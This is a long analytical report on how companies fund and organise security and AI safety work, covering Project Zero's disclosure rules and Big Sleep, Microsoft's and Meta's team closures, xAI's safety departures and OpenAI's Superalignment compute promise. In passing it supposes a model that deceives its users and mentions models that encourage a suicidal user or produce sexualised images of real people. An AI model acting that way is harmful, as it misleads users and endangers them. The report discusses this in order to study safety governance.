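For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let makers decide when the public would learn of a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019, since updated) explained that many repairs took over six months and some never came. Makers have little reason to hurry when they think nobody else knows about a flaw, so Project Zero began announcing in advance when it would publish each flaw.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
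|---|---|
| 2014 | After 90 days at the latest, or 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |
| February 2015 | Up to 14 days later if the maker has a repair nearly ready |
| January 2020 | On day 90, even if the maker repairs the flaw sooner |
| 2021 | 30 days after a repair that meets the deadline, otherwise on day 90 |
| November 2026 | On day 90, whether or not a repair exists |
| February 2027 | On day 60 |
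| January 2028 | On day 30 |

Willis (2020) announced a change partly meant to give users more time to install fixes. If a maker finished a fix on day 20, users had 70 days to install it before attackers could read the details. Under the "90+30" rule of 2021, a fix on day 47 led to publication 30 days later, on day 77, according to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Makers can agree to earlier publication.

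In July 2025 the team also began publicly naming the maker and the product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without technical details. Willis (2025) wanted to warn companies that build their products on someone else's software, such as phone makers that use another firm's chip drivers. These companies can take months to pass a fix on to their customers.

### What the counts show

By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and makers had repaired 95.5% before it published them. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since a 14-day extension became available, makers repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension.

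Flaws that Project Zero reported in 2019 took an average of 67 days to repair, compared with 52 days for those reported in 2021, according to Schoen (2022). Over those three years Microsoft averaged 83 days, Apple 69, Google 44 and the makers of Linux 25. Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the researchers' choice of targets could shift the averages as much as any change by the makers. Makers may also repair flaws reported by Project Zero faster than others because of its deadline, so the figures may make their handling of security in general look better than it is.

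The number of flaws found is a poor guide to why Google kept the team. Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* covers the first five years, when the team found about 320 a year. The total by mid-2025 implies only about 90 a year over the next six. The researchers may have moved to harder targets, but Google kept paying for the team despite the steep fall in the annual count.

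### What Google gets for its money

People see Google's ads on phones, browsers and computers that other companies may have made. If criminals make these products unsafe, people use the web less and Google shows fewer ads. Hackett also noted that the team's pressure gets other companies to fix flaws that crash Google's products.

Project Zero brings Google good publicity and, according to Motherboard, an excuse to examine its competitors' software and learn from their mistakes. It also helps with recruitment. Evans offered researchers the chance to do work they loved in public and without distraction, and the team attracted people whom other employers wanted. Two sources told Motherboard that Apple had tried to hire one of them, Ian Beer, who had found more than 30 flaws in the iPhone's operating system.

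Apart from a few engineers who work with Project Zero part-time, Google's other staff do not see the team's reports about outside software before publication, so Google cannot protect its own systems first. It therefore benefits from each repair in the same way as every other user. Google can justify paying for the whole team because so many people use its services that its share of the benefit is large.

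Other big companies also benefit from Project Zero, and they can leave the cost to Google. A company's headquarters can make its own divisions share the cost of such research, but nobody can make Apple or Microsoft contribute. Microsoft started a programme to find flaws in other firms' products in 2008, but in 2019 the programme had no full-time researchers and Microsoft had no plans to add any. Ben Hawkes, who then led Project Zero, was trying to interest other companies in a coalition of similar teams. Facebook would not comment on whether it planned a team like Google's, and Apple and Amazon did not reply.

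### Disputes with other makers

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on a set day each month. In its early days, Project Zero sometimes published a flaw shortly before the scheduled fix, and the resulting criticism led it to add the 14-day extension. Microsoft used the extension for 15 of the 80 flaws it fixed between 2019 and 2021. Apple publicly disputed some details of Beer's 2019 report on a campaign to hack iPhones in China.

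In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a Project Zero researcher, found that servers run by Cloudflare, which handles roughly a tenth of the world's web traffic, were leaking customers' private messages and login data. Cloudflare stopped the leak within hours but wanted more time to clear copies from search engines. Google insisted on publishing that Thursday. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the affair set back the company's growth by about a month, though he later agreed that Google had been right about the timing.

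Schneier (2017), in *Good Article About Google's Project Zero*, praised the work but thought that a team inside Google would always face accusations of targeting Google's competitors. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft received 26% of Project Zero's reports, Apple 23% and Google 16%. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of its reports for 2026, shows 107 filed by 3 November, of which 44 went to Apple and 14 to Google. Nearly all the Apple reports concern software that decodes images, so they may reflect one productive line of research, though a reader at Apple could reasonably wonder whether the team was targeting a competitor.

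### When the flaw is Google's own

Google's own products are a better test of the team's independence. Project Zero reports flaws in them through the same channel an outsider would use. On 3 November 2026, six of the flaws it had reported that year were past their deadline and still not fixed. Five were in Google's Android system or its Pixel phones, and two of those five had been open for 231 days. In 2025 Google took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws in a component called BigWave, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

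Google's browser engineers fix flaws much faster, so the delays seem to be a problem with its phone business rather than the whole company. The record reflects badly on Google as a phone maker but well on Project Zero, whose researchers publish their employer's missed deadlines beside Samsung's. The team's influence is limited, however, as the threat of publication has not got these phone flaws fixed on time, even though the researchers and the phone engineers work for the same company.

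### Big Sleep

In 2024 Project Zero and Chrome's security staff worked on Naptime, a system that gave language models specialised tools for finding flaws. Google DeepMind and Project Zero then built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. By November 2024 Big Sleep had found its first flaw in a real product, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The flaw was in SQLite, a database program that many other programs contain.

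In July 2025 Google Cloud claimed that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were about to use. This would be the clearest benefit yet, but Google refused to share details of how the agent had stopped the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders could not check the claim. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported that Google announced twenty more flaws the next month, including some in FFmpeg and ImageMagick, free programs for handling video and images. Big Sleep also found flaws in Chrome during 2025.

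Google says Chrome's security staff built another agent, based on Gemini, early in 2026, and that it found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. SecurityWeek reported that Chrome versions 149 and 150 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google credits the newer agent with that increase. Big Sleep was an earlier step in the same work, and the number of fixes does not measure its results.

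Project Zero's own reports rose from 36 in the first half of 2026 to 71 in the next four months. Silvanovich wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team was finding several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year. She gave this as one reason for the stricter rule of November 2026, since the researchers could no longer negotiate over each flaw. Attackers can also use AI to find the same flaws, and to identify a flaw from the patch that fixes it.

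That last point weakens Project Zero's older defence of publishing unrepaired flaws. The team used to argue that few attackers could turn one of its reports into a working attack, and that those who could would find flaws anyway. If AI makes it easy to turn reports into attacks, publishing an unrepaired flaw helps more attackers. Silvanovich answers that attackers are now more likely to have found the flaw already. Evidence from Google's threat researchers is consistent with both worries but doesn't show which is greater. Attackers used 141 known flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, but that was only 0.23% of those disclosed, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

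Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws while they were still learning to make repairs faster, and that they might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team therefore delayed the 30-day deadline until 2028. Makers had repaired 57 of the flaws on the 2026 list, in 48 days on average. They would have met a 60-day deadline for 36 of them and a 30-day deadline for only 19. Makers will probably speed up, as they did after 2014, but the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic, which also searches for flaws with AI, shortened its own deadlines in the same week.

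### Why the team has lasted

Project Zero's results are easy to check. A researcher can report a flaw with a program that demonstrates it, and the product's maker can run the program. A manager can therefore judge the quality of the work even in a year when the team finds few flaws. Google does not sell the flaws, but they have a market price because governments and criminals buy such flaws to use secretly. Motherboard valued the iPhone flaws Beer found at millions of dollars.

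Google's managers can also explain the team's purpose, because they remember a break-in that came through another company's software. The team is cheap, too. If a dozen researchers each cost $2 million a year, an invented and probably generous figure, the team would cost $24 million, or about 0.02% of Alphabet's operating profit in 2025. Computing for AI agents would add to that.

These explanations are based on a single team that survived, so they are partly guesswork. Brin's personal interest and Google's high profits may have mattered just as much.

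### Risks that have not yet appeared

Some AI safety research finds specific faults, as Project Zero does. A researcher who shows that a current Gemini model deceives its users has found a fault that the Gemini team can reproduce. A researcher who studies how to supervise future systems has no faulty product to report to its maker. Counting that person's papers measures activity, but it may take years to learn whether the methods work.

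The benefit to the company is also harder to identify. A risk that has not yet appeared has no equivalent of the 2009 break-in, so executives must rely on forecasts about which experts disagree. Project Zero's low cost is a closer parallel, at least for salaries, but computing for large experiments on advanced models could cost much more than the staff.

Google could apply Project Zero's 90-day deadline to faults in its own models, which would protect safety researchers from managers who dislike bad publicity. But the rule depends on software makers being able to fix most flaws within weeks. Developers may not know how to remove a harmful tendency from a trained model, and publishing a method for extracting weapons advice could do damage long after the deadline.

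## Microsoft and Meta: what happened when dedicated teams were closed

Microsoft and Meta employed people to look for harm that their own products might do. They mostly gave advice, and it is hard to prove that advice prevented anything, whereas Project Zero's researchers can prove that they have found a flaw by running a program. In 2022 and 2023 the two companies closed or broke up three such teams, and in 2025 Meta made deep cuts to its research laboratory. Neither company was short of money when it made most of these cuts.

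### Microsoft's advisers

Ethics and Society was a team in Microsoft's AI organisation that helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the news of its closure, reported that the team had roughly 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former member said that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product could do.

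By 2022 the team was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. Its tests of Bing Image Creator found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. In a memo, the team warned of harm to artists and to Microsoft's brand. It could recommend changes but not require them, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

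In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the staff that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but he promised that the team would survive and said that more of its work would move into the product teams. Most members transferred to other jobs at Microsoft, and those who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, while the company was cutting 10,000 jobs, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

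Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, gave a fuller answer that May in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). Nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, according to *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (Mackie, 2023). Seven members of Ethics and Society had lost their jobs, and most of the others had moved elsewhere in the company. Crampton said Microsoft had learned from experience which structures worked best for getting responsible AI practices adopted across the company.

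Microsoft saved little by closing Ethics and Society. If each of the team's seven members cost $400,000 a year, a hypothetical figure, the closure saved $2.8 million a year. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion of revenue a year. A week's delay in winning one point would therefore cost about $38 million in revenue, more than thirteen times the team's yearly cost. Executives who believed the $2 billion figure had a strong reason to remove anything that might slow a launch. There is no public evidence that the team had delayed a launch, and its members said they generally tried to support product development.

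### The office that remained

The Office of Responsible AI writes Microsoft's internal rules for AI and runs part of the review of products before their release. Before releasing a generative AI product, a team submits its risk management plan to experts elsewhere in the company, who can add requirements as well as recommendations. A second review, called Sensitive Uses, covers systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's account of how its IT department applies the rules, describes the software for recording these assessments as mandatory.

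Product managers could ignore Ethics and Society and still launch on time, but a manager who skips the review breaks a company rule and leaves a gap in a record that other people check. The rest of the company therefore regularly sends the office work, much as Google's Frontier Safety Framework creates work for DeepMind's testers.

Microsoft's yearly reports give some idea of how this work has grown.

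| Period | People working on responsible AI | Generative AI reviews | Operations by the AI Red Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 350, of whom 129 full-time | | |
| End of 2023 | Over 400, more than half full-time | | |
| 2024 | | More than 1,300 | 67 |
| 2025 | | | More than 100 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | | Nearly 2,500 | |

(The AI Red Team attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses and does not belong to any product team.)

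Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gives the staff figures for the end of 2023. They imply that full-time staff grew by more than half in about eight months, after Microsoft had closed its best-known team in the field. Part of the overall increase came from existing employees rather than new recruits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

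*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out that almost half of the 400 had only part-time or occasional duties. The group guessed that the 400 amounted to 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce, which an outside firm had put at 7,133 in March 2023. That comparison is rough, because some of the 400 work in sales or policy and might not count as AI staff, but the group was right that the figure of 400 overstated the effort.

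The new full-time staff worked on shared infrastructure, red-teaming and assessing whether products were ready to launch. A reviewer assessing a launch has to start from the product, whereas a member of Ethics and Society could spend months on a question that no product team had asked, such as who should own a picture that imitates a living painter.

Handling nearly 2,500 reviews a year, about ten every working day, also limits how much attention each product can get. To cope, Microsoft has product staff answer a few factual questions, which route them to the requirements that suit the level of risk. It also trains "champions" in each division to advise colleagues on the rules and help them prepare. The number of reviews rises with the number of products regardless of the checks' quality, and outsiders can't tell from it how many launches the reviewers delayed or stopped.

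Microsoft has since resumed some of the closed team's work under another name. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, before any formal policy covers them. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the programme gives early guidance to the teams building such systems. This resembles the work that the former member of Ethics and Society described as writing rules where there were none.

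The review also helps Microsoft's sales. Nearly 30% of the more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026 were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) cites a survey in which over 30% of respondents called the lack of tools for governance and risk management the main barrier to adopting AI. The survey carried Microsoft's name, and the company sells such tools, so the figure may overstate the business case. The office can still use it to argue for its budget, an argument Ethics and Society never had.

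The Responsible AI Council sits at the top of the system and meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott. Montgomery had named Scott as one of the two executives pressing for speed. Scott can hold back a product if the reviewers persuade him, which few heads of an ethics team could do, but he also hears the case for launching it. A committee of the board also receives regular reports.

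### Meta's three cuts

Meta's Responsible Innovation team did much the same job as Ethics and Society. It had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, who consulted outside specialists and users about the harm that new products might cause. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded it. Meta said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not guarantee them new jobs.

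A separate Responsible AI team, which studied problems such as Meta's algorithms treating some groups of users unfairly, lasted another year. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting it up. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to the group that runs Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the people it had moved would continue to support that work across the company.

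In October 2025 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division Meta had created that summer. The cuts affected product and infrastructure teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing laboratory for fundamental AI research. They did not affect TBD Lab, the small group that builds the company's largest models, and Meta kept hiring for it. Although FAIR was never a safety team, much of its research had no immediate use in a product, so it depended on Meta's advertising profits just as a safety team would.

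In the same week, Meta also cut jobs in the organisation that checks new products for privacy and other risks, and told staff that automated checks could now do more of the work. Microsoft was expanding its reviews over the same period, so not every company in the industry had to make such cuts.

Meta continued its safety research. In early 2026 Summer Yue was director of alignment at Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds and releases Meta's models. Most of the Responsible AI team had also ended up in that division after the split.

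### Money, speed and chips

A shortage of money is at best a weak explanation for Meta's first closure. Meta's operating profit did fall from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022, and the company announced 11,000 redundancies that November, but two dozen people at $400,000 each would cost less than $10 million a year.

Financial pressure does not explain the later cuts. Meta's operating profit had recovered to $46.8 billion in 2023 and reached $83.3 billion in 2025. If each of the 600 people cost Meta $1 million a year, an invented figure that is probably too high, the cuts would save $600 million a year, or 0.7% of the 2025 profit. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025.

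Managers at both companies gave speed as the reason. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and Montgomery at Microsoft had cited the pressure to move fast. This is believable, since every extra group with a say in a product takes up somebody's time, but it explains why a company might want fewer teams better than it explains which teams Meta cut. TBD Lab's researchers also spend time in meetings, yet Meta was recruiting more of them. The choice between FAIR and TBD Lab depended on whose work the executives thought mattered more.

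Competition for compute is harder to test as an explanation for the cuts. Fewer researchers request fewer chips, and Meta wanted as many chips as possible for its largest models. But Meta could have reduced FAIR's allocation and kept its staff. The cuts also included infrastructure staff, whose job was to make computing capacity available. Competition for compute may have made FAIR's work look more expensive, but the known facts do not show that it caused the redundancies.

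These cuts look like the ones Schnure described at oil companies in 1986, where managers with plenty of cash cut work they had come to see as less worthwhile.

### When a finding becomes evidence

Safety research carries a legal risk that most other research does not, because a study showing that a product hurts people can help those people win a lawsuit. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company can usually withhold confidential legal advice, but it cannot keep a research finding secret just by sending a copy to its lawyers. If the study shows that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, a jury may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, on top of compensation for the victim.

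Platformer mentioned this risk in connection with Ethics and Society, and the team's memo about Bing Image Creator illustrates it. The memo described the risk to artists and to Microsoft's brand as "real and significant enough to require redress", wording that could be strong evidence for an artist suing Microsoft.

An invented example shows how this discourages research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product harms its users. If it does, and the company has never studied the matter, the company can expect to pay damages of 20. A study costs 2. If the study finds harm, the company can repair the product for 30 and still expect to pay damages of 5 for past harm, or it can do nothing and expect to pay 60, because the study would prove that it knew. It would choose the repair, for a total of 35. The expected cost is therefore 19.5 with the study (2 plus half of 35) and 10 without it (half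 of 20). A company that cared only about its own costs would not do the study, even if the harm to users who never sue far exceeded the cost of the repair.

The law reduces this advantage in some cases. A court can hold a company negligent for a danger it should have discovered, so ignorance is only a partial defence. A company that studied a risk and acted on the result can also use the study to show that it took reasonable care. In the example, the study would be worth commissioning if damages for an unstudied harm were more than 39.

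In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, gave thousands of internal documents she had copied to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One slide from Instagram's research on teenagers read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta's objections were reasonable, but the slide was much easier to remember. Meta said that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that in 11 of the 12 areas the survey covered, teenage girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. It also said that some of the research had used very small samples.

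In October 2023 more than 40 American states sued Meta over harm to young users, most of them in one joint federal case, and relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages. The next month Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the Senate that he had sent senior executives survey results on how often teenagers received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. In filings made public in November 2025, the plaintiffs in related cases described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had picked out misleading quotations.

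Researchers then accused Meta of avoiding such evidence. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of Meta's virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee that after the 2021 leak the company's lawyers had screened research on children's safety and sometimes blocked it. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

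The following month, a judge in Washington, DC, took a similar view to the researchers. She ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers advised researchers on how to handle findings about teenagers, because the advice appeared aimed at limiting the company's liability. Meta disagreed and said it had not deleted any research.

Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their services since childhood. Meta was to pay 70% of that award. The plaintiffs in both trials showed jurors internal company documents. Meta said it would appeal. Neither sum is large compared with Meta's profits, but thousands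 of similar claims were pending.

The documents hurt Meta most where they seemed to show that it had found a problem and not acted on it, so acting on research is one way to reduce the danger. But commissioning less research, or letting lawyers choose the questions, is cheaper and quicker, and managers may do that instead, which could be worse for users. AI developers face the same choice. A test showing that a model encourages a suicidal user protects the company if engineers then fix the model, but becomes evidence against the company if it releases the model unchanged. Interpretability research is less exposed, since few of its results yet show that a particular product will hurt a particular person.

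### Moving researchers into product groups

Microsoft and Meta both said that safety work would continue inside the product groups, and there is a good case for putting it there. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could show that an image generator copied living artists but could not change the generator. A researcher who sits with the engineers hears about a plan before they have written much code, when it is still easy to change, and knows which fixes would make the product slower or worse. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan also works on training Gemini, which gives the safety staff who report to her a similar advantage.

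The drawback of moving researchers into a generative AI group is that their new manager has launch dates to meet and is judged on how many people use the product. Suppose a researcher needs six weeks to study a possible harm, but the release is in four. The manager can reasonably ask for a two-week test instead. There will be another urgent job by the next release, so the research can disappear without anyone deciding to stop it. If the company has closed its central team, the researcher can't appeal to it for support.

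Closing a dedicated team also makes its work harder for outsiders to track. A reporter can find out that a team of 30 has become a team of seven, but when the other 23 have joined product groups, it is very hard to learn whether they spend all their time on safety or an hour a week. The company can also truthfully say that most of them are still employed.

Microsoft now places its responsible AI champions in the product divisions but keeps the Office of Responsible AI and the AI Red Team outside them, so an engineer under pressure can point to a requirement that their own manager did not write. Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into product and infrastructure groups and later cut the staff who reviewed products for risk, which leaves more to the judgment of each group's manager. Nobody has published a comparison of how many harmful products each arrangement stopped, so the argument for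 Microsoft's is based more on incentives than on results.

Even a strong central review mostly helps with risks the rules already cover. Embedded staff are well placed to apply those rules, and reviewers to enforce them. Finding a new kind of harm takes people with time to look for it and a manager who accepts that a year's work may delay a launch or turn up nothing.

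## xAI inside SpaceX, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic on their own

xAI develops the chatbot Grok. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs the satellite-internet service Starlink. Elon Musk controls both. xAI now sits beside a profitable business that could pay for its safety research, as Google DeepMind does. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, so they pay for safety research from their sales of AI and from money they raise. If a profitable sister business made the difference, xAI's safety staff should be more secure than theirs. In fact several of the people who ran xAI's safety work left around the time of the merger.

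### What Starlink could pay for

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X. It now reports three segments: connectivity (mostly Starlink), space (the rocket business), and AI (xAI and X).

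On that basis, connectivity (Starlink) made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, space lost $0.7 billion and AI lost about $6.4 billion. Starlink's profit would have covered roughly two-thirds of the AI loss if SpaceX had spent none of it on rockets. SpaceX as a whole had an operating loss of $2.6 billion and spent $3 billion developing Starship, its next rocket, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026).

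The gap was much wider for investment in equipment. The combined companies invested $20.7 billion in 2025, of which $12.7 billion went to AI, $4.2 billion to connectivity and $3.8 billion to space, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Their adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, a rough guide to the cash a business produces before it invests, were $6.6 billion, so they had to find about $14 billion from reserves, lenders and investors.

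The 2025 figures are also partly hypothetical, because SpaceX did not yet own xAI and could not simply move Starlink's profit there, and xAI had its own backers. The actual cross-subsidy began with the merger. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment lost $2.5 billion and took $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX invested, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion that quarter, and it owed $29.1 billion. In June it offered shares worth $75 billion.

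| $bn | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result, connectivity | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Operating result, space | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Operating result, AI | −6.4 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| Operating result, whole company | −2.6 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Investment in AI | 12.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Investment in the other two segments | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The second-quarter figures come from Barchart and SiliconANGLE (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*, Channel 24's *SpaceX Ілона Маска наростила виторг на 161% за рік* and Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). The third-quarter result for the whole company is the sum of the segment results.

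In the second quarter, Starlink's profit was larger than the AI segment's loss, but investment in AI was more than nine times that profit. So Starlink helped to pay for xAI, while lenders and new shareholders paid for most of the chips and data centres.

### A second sister business

The AI segment made a profit in the third quarter mainly by renting computing capacity to other developers. Sriram names Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI among the customers and says the business is closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's. SpaceX reports a single operating result for the segment, which also includes X and Grok, so the profit does not show whether Grok covers its own costs. Rent from data centres may now be subsidising Grok, as Starlink's profit did earlier in the year.

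Much of that rent comes from a competitor. One customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* inferred that it was Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the whole AI segment earned in the third quarter of 2026.

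Safety experiments at SpaceX compete with paying customers for chips, as they do at Google, and one of SpaceX's customers will soon pay $3.1 billion a month.

### The people who left xAI

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced his departure on 10 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). By then, half of the founding team had left. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced within two weeks of the merger that they were leaving. That count covers engineers of every kind, but xAI also lost its head of product safety that winter, as well as Norman Mu, who led the team working on safety in the later stages of training.

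Mu wrote in his farewell message that his team had produced xAI's first Risk Management Framework, the company's written policy on severe risks, and its first model cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. The team had also put Grok through several rounds of safety training. xAI therefore had a working safety team and a published framework before these departures.

Former employees said that little safety work was left at xAI. One told The Verge that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This person said Musk saw safety measures as censorship and had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Another said many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Others called the safety organisation dead and said engineers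 released changes with very little review.

These people were anonymous and had recently left a company that was reorganising. At least one of them had gone before the February departures, according to Ha, and so may not have known the latest situation. Some staff were also frustrated that Grok had not caught up with its rivals. Musk said xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", much the same reason managers gave for the cuts at Microsoft and Meta.

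Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made similar claims under his own name. He sued the company in a California court in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that he told a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 about risks he saw in Grok. These are one man's allegations, but if they are accurate, xAI was neglecting safety at least five months before it joined SpaceX, so the merger did not start the problem.

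### "Everyone's job"

Musk replied to the former employees that "everyone's job is safety". He described a separate safety department as a powerless fake that exists to calm outsiders, and added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either. His defense of not having a separate team makes the former employees more credible, at least on that point.

His argument about powerless departments is reasonable, since Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could only recommend changes. But closing such a team doesn't give anyone else the power it lacked.

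The comparison with rockets and cars is weaker. A badly designed valve may make a rocket explode in public view, and government agencies license launches, crash-test cars and order recalls. An engineer who loosens Grok's restrictions may never hear about the person it harmed, and no American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release. When everyone is responsible for such a risk, each engineer can leave it to the others, just as divisions would if paying for a shared safety team were optional.

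Grok had already caused harm that a test before release could have caught. Around the start of 2026, people were widely using it to make images that "undressed" real people, which caused a worldwide outcry.

xAI could certainly have afforded a safety team. If 50 researchers cost $1 million each, an invented figure, the team would cost $50 million a year. SpaceX invested about $40 billion in AI in the first nine months of 2026, or 800 times as much. Starlink's profit and the shareholders' money reached xAI and went mostly into computing capacity, which Musk wanted. He was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, so nobody else at SpaceX could insist on a different use of the money. Investors were ready to buy the shares four months after the safety staff left, which suggests that few of them saw the departures as a reason to stay away.

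### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI, by contrast, made a public promise of resources. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this effort.

The last three words limited the promise to a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had already obtained or arranged by July 2023, however much it obtained later. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would use 2,000 units over the four years. The team's 20 units would be 1% of the total, while someone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 400.

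OpenAI also did not specify a schedule. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that its members never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could give the team very little until 2026 and still claim to be on track.

The team did badly under any of these readings. About six people familiar with it told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised amount. It had to rely on the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. It is unclear which total that percentage refers to, so it can't be compared directly with the 20%, but it is consistent with the earlier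 accounts.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly about the shortage, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (quoted by Wccftech). Sutskever resigned the same month. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team after about ten months and was moving its work into other research groups.

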